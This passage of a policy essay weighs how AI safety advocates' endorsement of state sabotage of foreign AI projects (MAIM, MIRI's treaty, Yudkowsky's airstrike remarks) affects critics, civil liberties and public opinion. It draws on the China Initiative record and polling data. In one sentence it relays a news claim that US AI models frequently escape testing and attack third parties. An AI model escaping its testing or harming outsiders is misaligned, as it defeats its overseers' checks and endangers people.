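They do not discuss sabotage, but one of their several examples of arms-race reasoning is TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in which Hendrycks and Schmidt presented MAIM to a general audience. That classification is only partly fair, because Hendrycks and Schmidt hoped the threat of sabotage would deter states from "pursuing unilateral power". However, competition is one of the three parts of the full strategy, alongside deterrence and nonproliferation.

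Starr's approach also raises the question, which Khlaaf and West don't ask, of who may decide how much risk of war from sabotage people should bear to reduce the risk from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that threats against data centres raised the yearly chance of nuclear war by one percentage point, and such a war would kill one person in ten. Each person's yearly risk of death would rise by 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times Starr's limit for nuclear power. MIRI could reply that even a 1% yearly chance of extinction from superintelligence would be a hundred times the limit.

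Starr's limit can't show which estimate is right, but his division of labour would stop the people who make the estimates from also choosing which risk to accept. Khlaaf and West want these choices made by bodies that include civil society, legislatures and judges, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would let a single government make them.

### What the critics have said about sabotage

Torres is the clearest example of an ethics critic who has condemned strikes on data centres. Torres's Truthdig essay focuses on Yudkowsky's article and on his answer to a social media question about how many people are allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence. He said that enough people should survive to form a viable reproductive population, which would leave a chance of "reaching the stars someday". Torres takes 40,000 as a cautious estimate of such a population, subtracts it from the number of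 people alive, and concludes that Yudkowsky would allow more than eight billion deaths.

Torres infers that Yudkowsky would accept the deaths of nearly everyone. In his article, Yudkowsky accepted only "some risk of nuclear exchange", and Torres acknowledges that Yudkowsky opposes nuclear first strikes. But the inference has some basis, because Yudkowsky's answer did set a minimum number of survivors, and many readers will remember the inference better than Yudkowsky's qualifications.

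Torres also discusses these statements alongside threats of private violence. The essay describes anonymous threats against Torres, and the minutes of a late 2022 AI safety workshop at which someone listed killing AI researchers as a strategy. Torres admits it is unclear how serious the participants were. Yudkowsky has said he never called for individual terrorism, and a government's action under a treaty is very different from an attack by one person. Even so, a critic who has received threats has good reason to worry about how followers will interpret a leader's talk of airstrikes.

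Public comments on airstrikes or MAIM by Gebru, Khlaaf or the AI Now Institute are hard to find. DAIR's reply to the pause letter came out the same week as Yudkowsky's article but did not mention his article. In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, a July 2026 interview, Gebru said that scientific incentives should be separate from corporations and the military. She would probably dislike a plan for states to stockpile cyberweapons, but she did not discuss one. Critics who consider superintelligence a fantasy may see little point in debating how states should deter one another from building it.

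### How much trust is left to lose

Endorsing sabotage would probably do little further damage to the movement's reputation among its best-known critics. With the likelihoods from the earlier Bayesian example, a critic who was already 90% sure that safety was a front for national advantage would become only 98% sure after an endorsement of sabotage aimed at rivals. Ethics critics are more likely to suspect the movement of serving corporations or a utopian ideology, but the calculation works the same way for any suspicion a critic already holds with high confidence.

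Torres's reaction fits this pattern. Torres wrote that worries from 2019 and 2021 were "no longer hypothetical", so the article on airstrikes confirmed an older suspicion. It still hurts the movement, because it gives critics better evidence. Before 2023, someone who called the movement dangerous had to rely on what philosophical papers might justify. Now they can quote a proposal in a major magazine, which may be more persuasive to people who have not taken a side.

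Losing the AI ethics researchers who are open to working with it would hurt the safety movement most. A researcher who studies algorithmic discrimination, for example, might be willing to help a safety group design an audit, but would have to defend the collaboration to sceptical colleagues. Each prominent call for force makes the collaboration harder to defend, even if the researcher knows that the group had nothing to do with the call.

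### Joint work at risk

Both communities want outsiders to examine AI systems and companies to be held accountable for harm. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits of the largest models and let the state's attorney general sue their developers. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, although its main concerns were digital replicas and jobs. Sabotage has no obvious connection to such a bill, so supporters could probably keep the two subjects separate.

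Endorsing sabotage would make limits on military AI harder to protect. Khlaaf and West want military systems to meet strict safety standards and comply with the laws of war. A safety group could campaign for such limits while favouring airstrikes or a larger cyber arsenal, but its partners could reasonably ask which position it would give up if the two conflicted.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, avoids this problem by leaving out enforcement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The public support condition is close to what Khlaaf and West want, and people can sign the statement without accepting any use of force. But if the movement's best-known members keep proposing airstrikes, potential signatories may wonder how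 the statement's organisers expect to enforce a ban.

Cooperation continued in 2026, but with difficulty. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a protest in Britain on 28 February that the safety group PauseAI organised with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, attended and complained that most of the speeches were generic left-wing attacks on big technology companies.

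Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at a protest in San Francisco on 21 March, when MIRI's draft treaty had been public for four months. The treaty did not prevent him from appearing alongside people worried about present harms, including speakers who talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. About 200 people joined the protest, compared with about 25 at earlier American safety protests. The organisers kept their demand simple, asking for a pause that each company would join if the others did, and avoided details on which the participants might have disagreed.

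Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to bring these causes together in Congress. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new data centres until Congress passes wider AI legislation. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls safety a "very junior partner" in this coalition, because environmental groups and unions have more supporters and stronger lobbies. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". The two sides have also backed rival candidates in Democratic primaries.

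Some ethics critics object to the alliance itself. After Sanders held a panel on existential risk, Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, criticised his "descent into doomerism" in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026). Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's warnings about extinction had alienated some people on the labour left.

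Neither newsletter mentions airstrikes or MAIM among the causes of friction. The partners argued about elections, closeness to AI companies and whether extinction is a serious danger, which would divide them even if nobody had endorsed sabotage. So far, there is little sign that such endorsements have broken up joint work.

That may be because the coalition has mostly campaigned for domestic laws, which governments can enforce without attacking anyone. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in September and said his legislation would direct the US government to work with other countries to prevent its development worldwide. His allies will then have to decide what should happen if a country refuses, and MIRI's published answer includes military attacks.

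## Why would civil libertarians object?

A government that wants to be able to sabotage a foreign AI project has to prepare in peacetime, and some of that preparation affects people at home. Officials must find out who is building what, keep their own plans secret and decide who may order an attack. If rivals are preparing too, officials will also look for saboteurs among domestic researchers. Civil libertarians have fought over such powers before, in disputes about terrorism, encryption and espionage. Much of what they said then was not about sabotaging AI, so applying it here involves some prediction.

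### What a sabotage policy needs at home

| Measure | Right or check affected | Does sabotage require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on researchers and firms | Privacy; freedom to associate with foreign colleagues | Yes, abroad; spying at home becomes likelier |
| Secrecy about targets | Public debate; access to the courts | Yes, if the sabotage is covert |
| Executive discretion | The legislature's control over the use of force | No, but fear of acting too late makes it likelier |
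| Tracking of AI chips | Owners' privacy and control of their property | No, but it makes the policy easier to run |
| Screening of insiders | Equal treatment; due process | No, but fear of a rival's sabotage makes it likelier |

A state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, so it has to spy first. Hendrycks and colleagues list surveillance of rival projects among the hard problems of deterrence. They expect espionage to make MAIM more stable, but they hope inspections will reduce the need for spying.

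In the United States, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches protects people inside the country far more than foreigners abroad. But American AI researchers write to foreign co-authors, and an agency that reads a foreigner's messages also reads the American's replies. The American Civil Liberties Union, on behalf of lawyers, journalists and human rights groups with foreign contacts, challenged a 2008 law that allowed this surveillance. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. An AI researcher who suspected interception would face the same obstacle.

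Deterrence needs less secrecy than covert sabotage. Under MAIM, voters could debate the escalation ladders that states published, but they still could not tell whether a particular secret operation had followed the announced policy.

Somebody must also decide when a foreign project has become too dangerous. The evidence would be technical and disputed, and a president who feared acting too late might act without waiting for Congress. MIRI's draft treaty makes this easier by letting one state act first and face review afterwards. But sabotage doesn't require the president to bypass Congress. Large data centres take many months to build, so a legislature would often have time to vote, at least in a closed session.

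A civil libertarian might add that governments that stockpile software flaws for cyber attacks leave their own citizens exposed to them.

### Chips and the control of computing

Hendrycks and colleagues want anyone who sells high-end AI chips to apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from tamper-evident cameras. Software built into the chips could report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. It could also disable a chip if it crossed a border without permission or the supplier did not regularly renew its authorisation.

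These measures are mainly meant to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They support sabotage indirectly, because Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence works only if the chips stay with governments that respond rationally to threats.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to a similar technology long before anyone proposed MAIM. In 2003 its technologist Seth Schoen criticised remote attestation, in which a computer proves to an outside party what software it is running. He warned that companies could use it to control computers against their owners' wishes, and he wanted owners to be able to override it. He was writing about personal computers, though, and an override would defeat the purpose of a chip control. In the 1990s the EFF also backed a lawsuit against American export controls on encryption software, in which judges accepted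 that source code is protected speech. That argument would do much less to help someone export chips than to help someone publish an AI program.

Supporters of chip controls reply that such controls are ordinary enforcement. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, and governments have long licensed trade in materials for nuclear and chemical weapons without becoming police states. This is a good answer for licences and inspections, which would affect companies with data centres but hardly any laptop owners. It is weaker for chips that need continuing permission to run, because whoever grants the permission could withdraw it for reasons unrelated to smuggling, though a law could limit those reasons and let owners appeal.

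Some supporters of deterrence also argue that it needs less surveillance than a global ban. Hendrycks and colleagues rate their whole strategy, which includes MAIM, as "medium control" and a pause on AI as "high control". A state that only wants to prevent a bid for dominance can concentrate on a few very large projects. MIRI's treaty would also have to account for much smaller clusters in every member country.

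In 2023, Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the libertarian case against such plans, arguing that global control of computing would be unworkable and would itself endanger freedom. His criticism applies directly to a treaty like MIRI's but only partly to MAIM, which needs no world authority.

The comparison favours deterrence only while dangerous AI requires enormous data centres. If better methods made small clusters sufficient, a state relying on sabotage would have to search for those too, and do so in secret. Treaty inspectors could work under published rules and give owners notice of their visits. A civil libertarian could therefore reasonably prefer treaty inspections, which would be wider in scope but more open.

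### Why suspicion would fall on foreign-born researchers

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a rival might recruit or blackmail insiders to damage an AI project. They also report that at most American AI companies a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. A security manager who believes both has a reason to watch Chinese colleagues more closely, even if none of them has done anything wrong.

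Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose the harshest response, removing Chinese researchers en masse, because they think it would send talented people abroad and weaken American AI. They call the measures needed to keep secrets from a superpower "ineffective, self-destructive". They want easier immigration for AI scientists, and cite a survey in which 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties. But these arguments are about national advantage, and would no longer apply if officials decided that the country no longer needed the researchers.

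Two of their other proposals would worry civil libertarians more. They suggest revising the legal limits on background checks, which they say exist "for fear of discriminatory practices", so that companies can vet applicants thoroughly. They also want governments and companies to share information about employees a developer has fired and judged a high security risk. A researcher with such a record might be unable to find work in the industry. Due process would require letting the researcher see the accusation and answer it before an independent reviewer.

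Screening for a rare offence also produces many false accusations. Suppose 10,000 researchers have ties to a rival country and 10 of them secretly work for its government. A screening method that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag 9 agents and about 200 innocent people. More than 95% of the people flagged would be innocent. Investigators would then need a second, more careful check before anyone lost a job.

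A consistent supporter of MAIM has some reason to oppose heavy screening because, as Delaney pointed out, the threat of sabotage works only if AI projects remain vulnerable to it. But a company that hears about the threat will want to protect itself, even if staying vulnerable would make the standoff more stable.

### The record of the China Initiative

The US Department of Justice's China Initiative, begun in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, is the best recent evidence of what can happen to scientists when a government looks for a rival's agents among them. It had nothing to do with AI safety and ended three years before MAIM appeared.

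*Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reports Justice Department figures showing that, in nearly three years, prosecutors had charged 12 people at academic institutions and convicted four. The government presented no evidence of espionage or trade-secret theft in any of those four cases. Outside universities, 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or trade-secret theft had produced four convictions or guilty pleas.

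Later and broader counts are higher. Law360's *Overheated* counted nearly two dozen indicted academics. Prosecutors had accused the overwhelming majority of making errors on government paperwork or false statements to investigators, and more cases had ended in dismissal than in conviction.

Even the people who won their cases lost a great deal:

- Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, was arrested in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up, and a year later prosecutors dropped every charge.
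- The University of Tennessee fired Anming Hu after his arrest in February 2020 and reinstated him only after a judge had acquitted him.
- A judge acquitted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, of defrauding two government funding agencies, as Thomas (2022) reported in *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*. Tao's conviction for a false statement survived until an appeals court overturned it in 2024.

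There were signs of ethnic bias before the Initiative began. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* analysed a random sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases, with 187 defendants, brought between 1997 and 2015. Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. The analysis inferred ethnicity from names, and some causes of the difference may be benign.

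ACLU lawyers Gorski and Toomey (2021) wrote that research on these prosecutions had shown that concerns about bias were well founded, and that the government had targeted Asian communities well beyond the cases the research covered. When prosecutors dropped the charges against Chen, Toomey called the China Initiative a "discriminatory program", according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). Neither statement mentions sabotage or AI safety, but the ACLU would have the same reason to object if a sabotage policy led officials to treat Chinese origin as a warning sign.

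The other side also has a serious argument. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes Chinese economic espionage as an elaborate system that includes hacking, theft by insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. Burnham (2026), an analyst at the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wants the US government to expand its screening of academics with "clear or suspected ties to Beijing". The libertarian Cato Institute accepts that some cases are very serious but wants security officials to justify their alarm with systematic evidence. The disagreement is more about how much suspicion should be enough than about whether spies exist. The Initiative's record favours the critics on that point, because many of the scientists whose cases collapsed had "suspected ties".

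The department ended the Initiative in February 2022. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022), then head of its National Security Division, maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the cases. He conceded that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also argued that the loss of trust could damage national security.

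### What it did to scientists

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of that 45% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want to avoid federal grants.

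These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. The survey was run for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group that scientists founded after Chen's arrest, and did not use a random sample. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of participants and their wish to give acceptable answers could have exaggerated the harm. Anti-Asian hostility during the pandemic also contributed, since 83% of respondents had experienced insults outside work in the past year. Even so, 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

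Records of scientists' moves are better evidence than their stated intentions. Xie and colleagues used more than 2.3 million papers to trace scientists of Chinese origin who moved from the United States back to China. The number returning was rising steadily before 2018, and in most fields it rose faster afterward. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent computer scientist at UCLA, announced his return in 2019 and went on to lead an AI institute at Peking University. Better funding in China attracted many of these scientists, so the China Initiative can explain only part of the movement.

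The economist Ruixue Jia and her co-authors used data on more than 102,000 scientists from 2015 to 2020 to compare American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those whose foreign colleagues were elsewhere. The scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive during the investigations, particularly when the researchers accounted for publication quality. This comparison accounts for changes that affected all international science, but it can't separate fear of investigation from other effects of worsening relations with China.

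Students changed their plans as well. According to Fair Observer, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found in *Building a Wall Around Science* that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. The period begins two years before the Initiative, so these figures reflect general political tension.

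Some of the researchers who left or stopped collaborating could have worked on AI safety in the United States, or kept up contacts with Chinese scientists that the movement needs. If a safety group endorses sabotage, the Chinese researchers on its own staff may also wonder whether it would defend them if they were investigated.

### A revival under other names

In September 2025, a House committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with an instruction for the Justice Department to restore the China Initiative's policies. Lawmakers removed the instruction in January 2026, after 82 groups supported a letter against it (Samson 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*).

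Investigations increased anyway, according to lawyers who defend scientists. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, said in June that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Seth 2026, *China Initiative 2.0*). He had seen a large increase in investigations of researchers linked to China, though most had not led to charges. Another lawyer, Clay Zhu, said the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which attracts less attention (NextShark, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Both men speak from their own practice, and nobody has published a full count.

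In *美重啟中國計畫？* ("Is the US restarting the China Initiative?", 2026), the Taiwanese news site United Daily News relays reports from *Science* and *The Chronicle of Higher Education* about four Chinese postdoctoral researchers whom the US government convicted and then removed from the country. In one case, prosecutors called a wheat fungus a potential weapon of agricultural terrorism, although plant scientists said the strain was already widespread in the United States. Other cases were about customs labels on common laboratory materials.

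Roger Innes, a biologist at Indiana University, had written expert testimony that the fungus was no threat to security. In May 2026 officers closed his laboratory without warning, and Innes called this retaliation for speaking up. The university said the Department of Agriculture had asked for the closure, but the department denied it. If Innes is right, suspicion of foreign researchers led to an American being punished for his speech.

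These cases are about biology, but an official who can treat a customs labeling problem as a security case could do the same with an AI researcher's undeclared laptop. Talk of sabotage would give that official a better justification, because possible foreign sabotage of an AI project is easier to present as a national emergency than a fungus sample is.

### Would warrants, oversight or public rules be enough?

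Warrants would help most with domestic surveillance. A judge could demand specific evidence against a researcher and refuse to accept nationality or foreign co-authors as a substitute. But a warrant authorises a search, and nobody would ask an American judge to approve an attack on a data centre in another country. Judges also review intelligence warrants in secret, usually hearing only from the government.

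Congress has more say over the attack itself. American law requires the president to approve covert action in writing and to inform the intelligence committees, or in exceptional cases only eight congressional leaders. These members can object in private and cut off later funding, but they can't veto an operation or tell the public about it. In 2018 Congress classified secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the rule on written approval, though the armed services committees still receive reports on them. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring written presidential approval for any cyber attack on an AI project.

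Public rules could settle in advance which projects count as targets, how strong the evidence must be and which uses of personal data are forbidden. When the China Initiative ended, Olsen promised that his division would supervise academic cases and weigh intent, the importance of any false statement and the connection to national security. That was only a policy, so his successors were free to drop it. Rules for sabotage would need to be in a statute to bind later administrations.

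The China Initiative was exposed largely because prosecutors had to present their evidence in open court, where judges and defence lawyers could show how weak some of it was. Even a good statute would not subject sabotage to that check, because a covert operation has no defendant and ends without a verdict. If the government sabotaged a harmless project by mistake, the foreign researchers with the best evidence of the error would have no right to a hearing, and the officials who knew about it would be forbidden to disclose it. An independent body with full access to secret files could review each operation and publish its findings after a few years. That would answer part of the civil libertarian objection, but it would come too late to stop the operation.

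## How does the public react?

Civil libertarians and AI ethics researchers follow AI policy closely, but most voters don't. Little is known about what voters think of state sabotage. No one seems to have published a poll or experiment on whether people would support a cyber attack or an airstrike on a foreign AI project, or tested whether a safety advocate who calls for one loses the public's trust.

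The poll question closest to state sabotage comes from a June 2024 survey of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME. Half wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building powerful AI, through safety rules and demanding tests, while 23% preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The first option has nearly the same aim as MIRI's draft treaty, but it doesn't mention force, so respondents could have imagined anything from export rules to bombing. The pollster, the AI Policy Institute, also campaigns for more caution in AI development.

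### Slowing down without falling behind

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 47% wanted American companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

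Many of the same people don't want to lose to China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, most of whom think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Very few want to stop AI development completely. (The 30% in the Quinnipiac poll probably liked the condition that the stop would end once the systems passed a safety evaluation.) However, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that when the Associated Press asked what the government should prioritize, slightly under half rated competing with China as highly important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

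Poll results depend heavily on which alternatives pollsters offer. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. When pollsters make voters choose between safety and speed, voters usually choose safety. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) also found that a majority supported stricter rules, even at the risk of losing the American lead.

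Public support for sabotage would probably depend just as much on how the question is worded. A pollster who asked people to choose between disabling a dangerous Chinese project and letting China finish it would find much more support for sabotage than one who also listed inspections or sanctions as options.

A treaty has some support, though many Americans doubt that China would keep to one. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it. But in a poll by the Republican-aligned America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans said they did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Someone with that view might want a treaty backed by force, as MIRI does, or might see no point in signing one.

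### Who might support sabotage, and why

Republicans and Democrats would have different reasons to support sabotage. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI. In an October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of Americans said the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction. The table shows the answers by party beside two results from the other polls. Pew's figures include people who only lean toward a party.

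| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% | Pew Research Center |
| The US should control AI exports to adversaries | 61% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |

Democrats, who care less about beating China, would therefore be most receptive to an argument for sabotage based on extinction. Republicans are less worried about extinction and would respond better to an argument based on national rivalry. Anyone trying to win a majority would be tempted to use both, but the rivalry argument makes outsiders suspect that safety is a front.

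Advocates may also find it easier to appeal to fear of hostile people than to fear of AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). The warning about one state's monopoly, which is part of the case for MAIM, may therefore persuade the public more easily than MIRI's argument that nobody could control superintelligence.

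RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) suggests that worry about China has little to do with AI itself. In a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring, 72% rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI attached more importance to American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. People who supported sabotage because of this worry might not care whether the Chinese project was unsafe.

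In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, and a third were not sure. People who think their country is losing a dangerous race may regard disabling the leading country's project as self-defence.

### Support for real and imagined attacks

A rival's behaviour can change people's minds about AI weapons. Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but support rose to 53% if other nations developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) says American defence officials describe competition with China similarly. However, building a weapon in response to a rival is a milder step than attacking the rival.

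Experiments on preventive strikes are a closer comparison to state sabotage. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. They told participants that attacking its nuclear sites would stop it, and varied whether the country was a democracy. When the country was not a democracy, just over half of American participants supported an attack, compared with about a third of British participants. Support was more than ten percentage points lower in both countries when the target was a democracy, partly because participants felt less threatened by it and had stronger moral objections to attacking it.

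China is not a democracy, so on this evidence many Americans might approve of a strike on a Chinese AI project. But the experiment made the choice easier than it would be in reality. Participants knew when the bomb would be ready and that the attack would work, whereas experts disagree about whether superintelligence is close and whether sabotage would delay it for long. China also already has nuclear weapons and could use them to retaliate.

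Approval can be lower when a government actually attacks. After the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, a CNN poll found that 56% of Americans disapproved and 44% approved, with a large gap between the parties. Later that year, nearly two-thirds of the 2,507 adults in a Reagan Foundation (2025) survey thought it was better for the United States to take the lead in international events. People can evidently want an active foreign policy and still disapprove of a particular attack.

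The public may object less to cyber attacks than to conventional ones. *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, 2019) found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. Its survey covered attacks on the United States, so the finding applies only indirectly to attacks by the United States. Still, people who see a cyber attack as less serious when they are the victims will probably see it the same way when their own government is responsible. If so, MAIM, which relies mainly on cyber attacks, should be easier to defend in public than a treaty enforced by airstrikes.

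If the American public approved of sabotage, an endorsement might improve the movement's reputation in the United States while damaging it in China. The polls above cover only Americans, so they can't show how the public in a target country would respond.

### How people received Yudkowsky's article

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* came up at a White House press briefing within a day of its publication in March 2023. Peter Doocy of Fox News told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert from MIRI had warned that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause. He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Reporters laughed. Jean-Pierre replied that the government had a process for managing the risks and opportunities of AI.

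Doocy's question, the most famous moment in the article's reception, was about Yudkowsky's forecast and his demand for a pause, not about airstrikes. Business Insider's headline likewise focused on the call for a worldwide ban. So the airstrike passage did not take all the attention in the first days. The laughter suggests that the forecast alone was enough to make many listeners dismiss Yudkowsky.

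Opponents of AI regulation found the passage more useful. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay against what he considered a panic about AI. He wrote that some people who feared AI were calling for measures that went as far as airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war. He took this as a reason to question their motives as well as their arguments, which he said he would not normally do. He was writing about a whole group of believers in AI risk, most of whom had never proposed an airstrike, and so held the movement responsible for one member's proposal. The essay isn't evidence that the movement lost support, because Andreessen invests in AI companies and opposed its policies anyway.

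Yudkowsky soon tried to correct the harshest readings. In an addendum, he said he had deliberately written plainly about force because he thought writers should admit that laws and treaties ultimately depend on it. He denied proposing a nuclear first strike and said he would have stated it very clearly if he had meant one. In April, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked him on stage about the violence his plan might require. Yudkowsky answered that he meant international agreements backed by state force, including against countries that did not sign. He said he had not proposed violence by individuals, which he thought would not work.

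These clarifications answer the charges of nuclear aggression and terrorism. They don't answer the objection to bombing a country outside the treaty, because Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. MIRI later put the same position into legal language in its draft treaty. The clarifications also take longer to state than the airstrike remark, which a critic can quote in a few words, because they have to explain the treaty, the sanctions and the conditions for using force.

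The passage on airstrikes did draw some readers' attention away from the treaty. Critics such as Andreessen and Torres focused on force and said little about tracking chips or capping the computing power used for training. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum also spent much of their discussion on whether the airstrikes were defensible. But these people already had strong views about AI risk. Someone who saw only the White House exchange on television would have learned that an expert wanted a pause, but might never have heard that he wanted it enforced with airstrikes.

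The passage's effect on how much attention the treaty received is harder to judge. An article that proposed only chip tracking and limits on training might have been less controversial but also less widely read. Yudkowsky could have kept the policy but described inspections and sanctions first, as MIRI's draft does, so that readers first saw how a country could avoid an attack.

### Whom journalists blamed in 2026

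The CNAS report that angered Chinese commentators in September 2026 also attracted mockery in English. The technology site TechRadar added to its headline that nothing encourages innovation "like blowing up your rivals". In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), Joe Wilkins of the site Futurism was sarcastic about the "brilliant idea" of bombing Chinese data centres and questioned whether AGI is possible at all.

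Both headlines identify Stokes by his former job in the Obama administration, and Wilkins adds his position at a prominent Washington think tank. TechRadar criticises the United States and never mentions the AI safety movement. It asks how anyone could verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. Readers who disliked the proposal would have blamed security officials, much as readers of Global Times did. The English-language stories that recalled Yudkowsky's article did give readers a link to the movement, but mentioning his earlier proposal is not the same as blaming him for the new one.

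TechRadar also used safety concerns to argue against sabotage. It said that only the United States has AI companies whose models frequently escape testing and attack third parties, and suggested that Americans consider their own record before deciding who can be trusted with AGI. A safety advocate might agree with all of this. If other journalists reason the same way, evidence that AI is dangerous could weaken public support for American sabotage, because it shows that the danger exists in the United States too.

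The coverage made Stokes sound more aggressive than he was. He had written that a state behind in the race could try to sabotage the leader. Wilkins quotes this correctly, but TechRadar wrote that Stokes thought the United States "should" do so. If a safety researcher published a similar study, journalists might well report it as an endorsement, even if the researcher had carefully separated studying sabotage from endorsing it.

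### Attention, disapproval and lost support

Doocy's question shows that Yudkowsky's article got attention, and the jokes in TechRadar show that a journalist disapproved of bombing data centres. Neither shows that anyone stopped supporting AI safety. Showing that would require an example of someone who had favoured the movement's proposals or trusted its researchers and changed their mind because of the endorsement.

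Opinion polls show no collapse in public support for the movement's aims. YouGov polls soon after Yudkowsky's article found that most Americans favoured a six-month pause on some AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, has since reported that 64% of adults want an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. But support might have been higher without the talk of airstrikes. Many respondents had probably never heard of that passage, and people can want AI to slow down without trusting the groups that campaign for it.

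An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign participants to read one of four descriptions of a fictional safety group that wants an international limit on AI training. The first would not mention enforcement, the second would add sanctions, the third would add cyber attacks as a last resort, and the fourth would add airstrikes. Participants would then say whether they supported the limit, trusted the group, and trusted a second safety group that had said nothing about force. The last question would measure how far distrust spreads, as Zhang did with *Nature* and American scientists.

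The researchers would need about 1,600 participants for each version, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 45%. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any loss of trust had lasted. Repeating the experiment with a Chinese project as the target in some versions and an American one in others would show how much support for sabotage depends on whose project it is.

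## Does endorsement tie safety to a national agenda it cannot steer?

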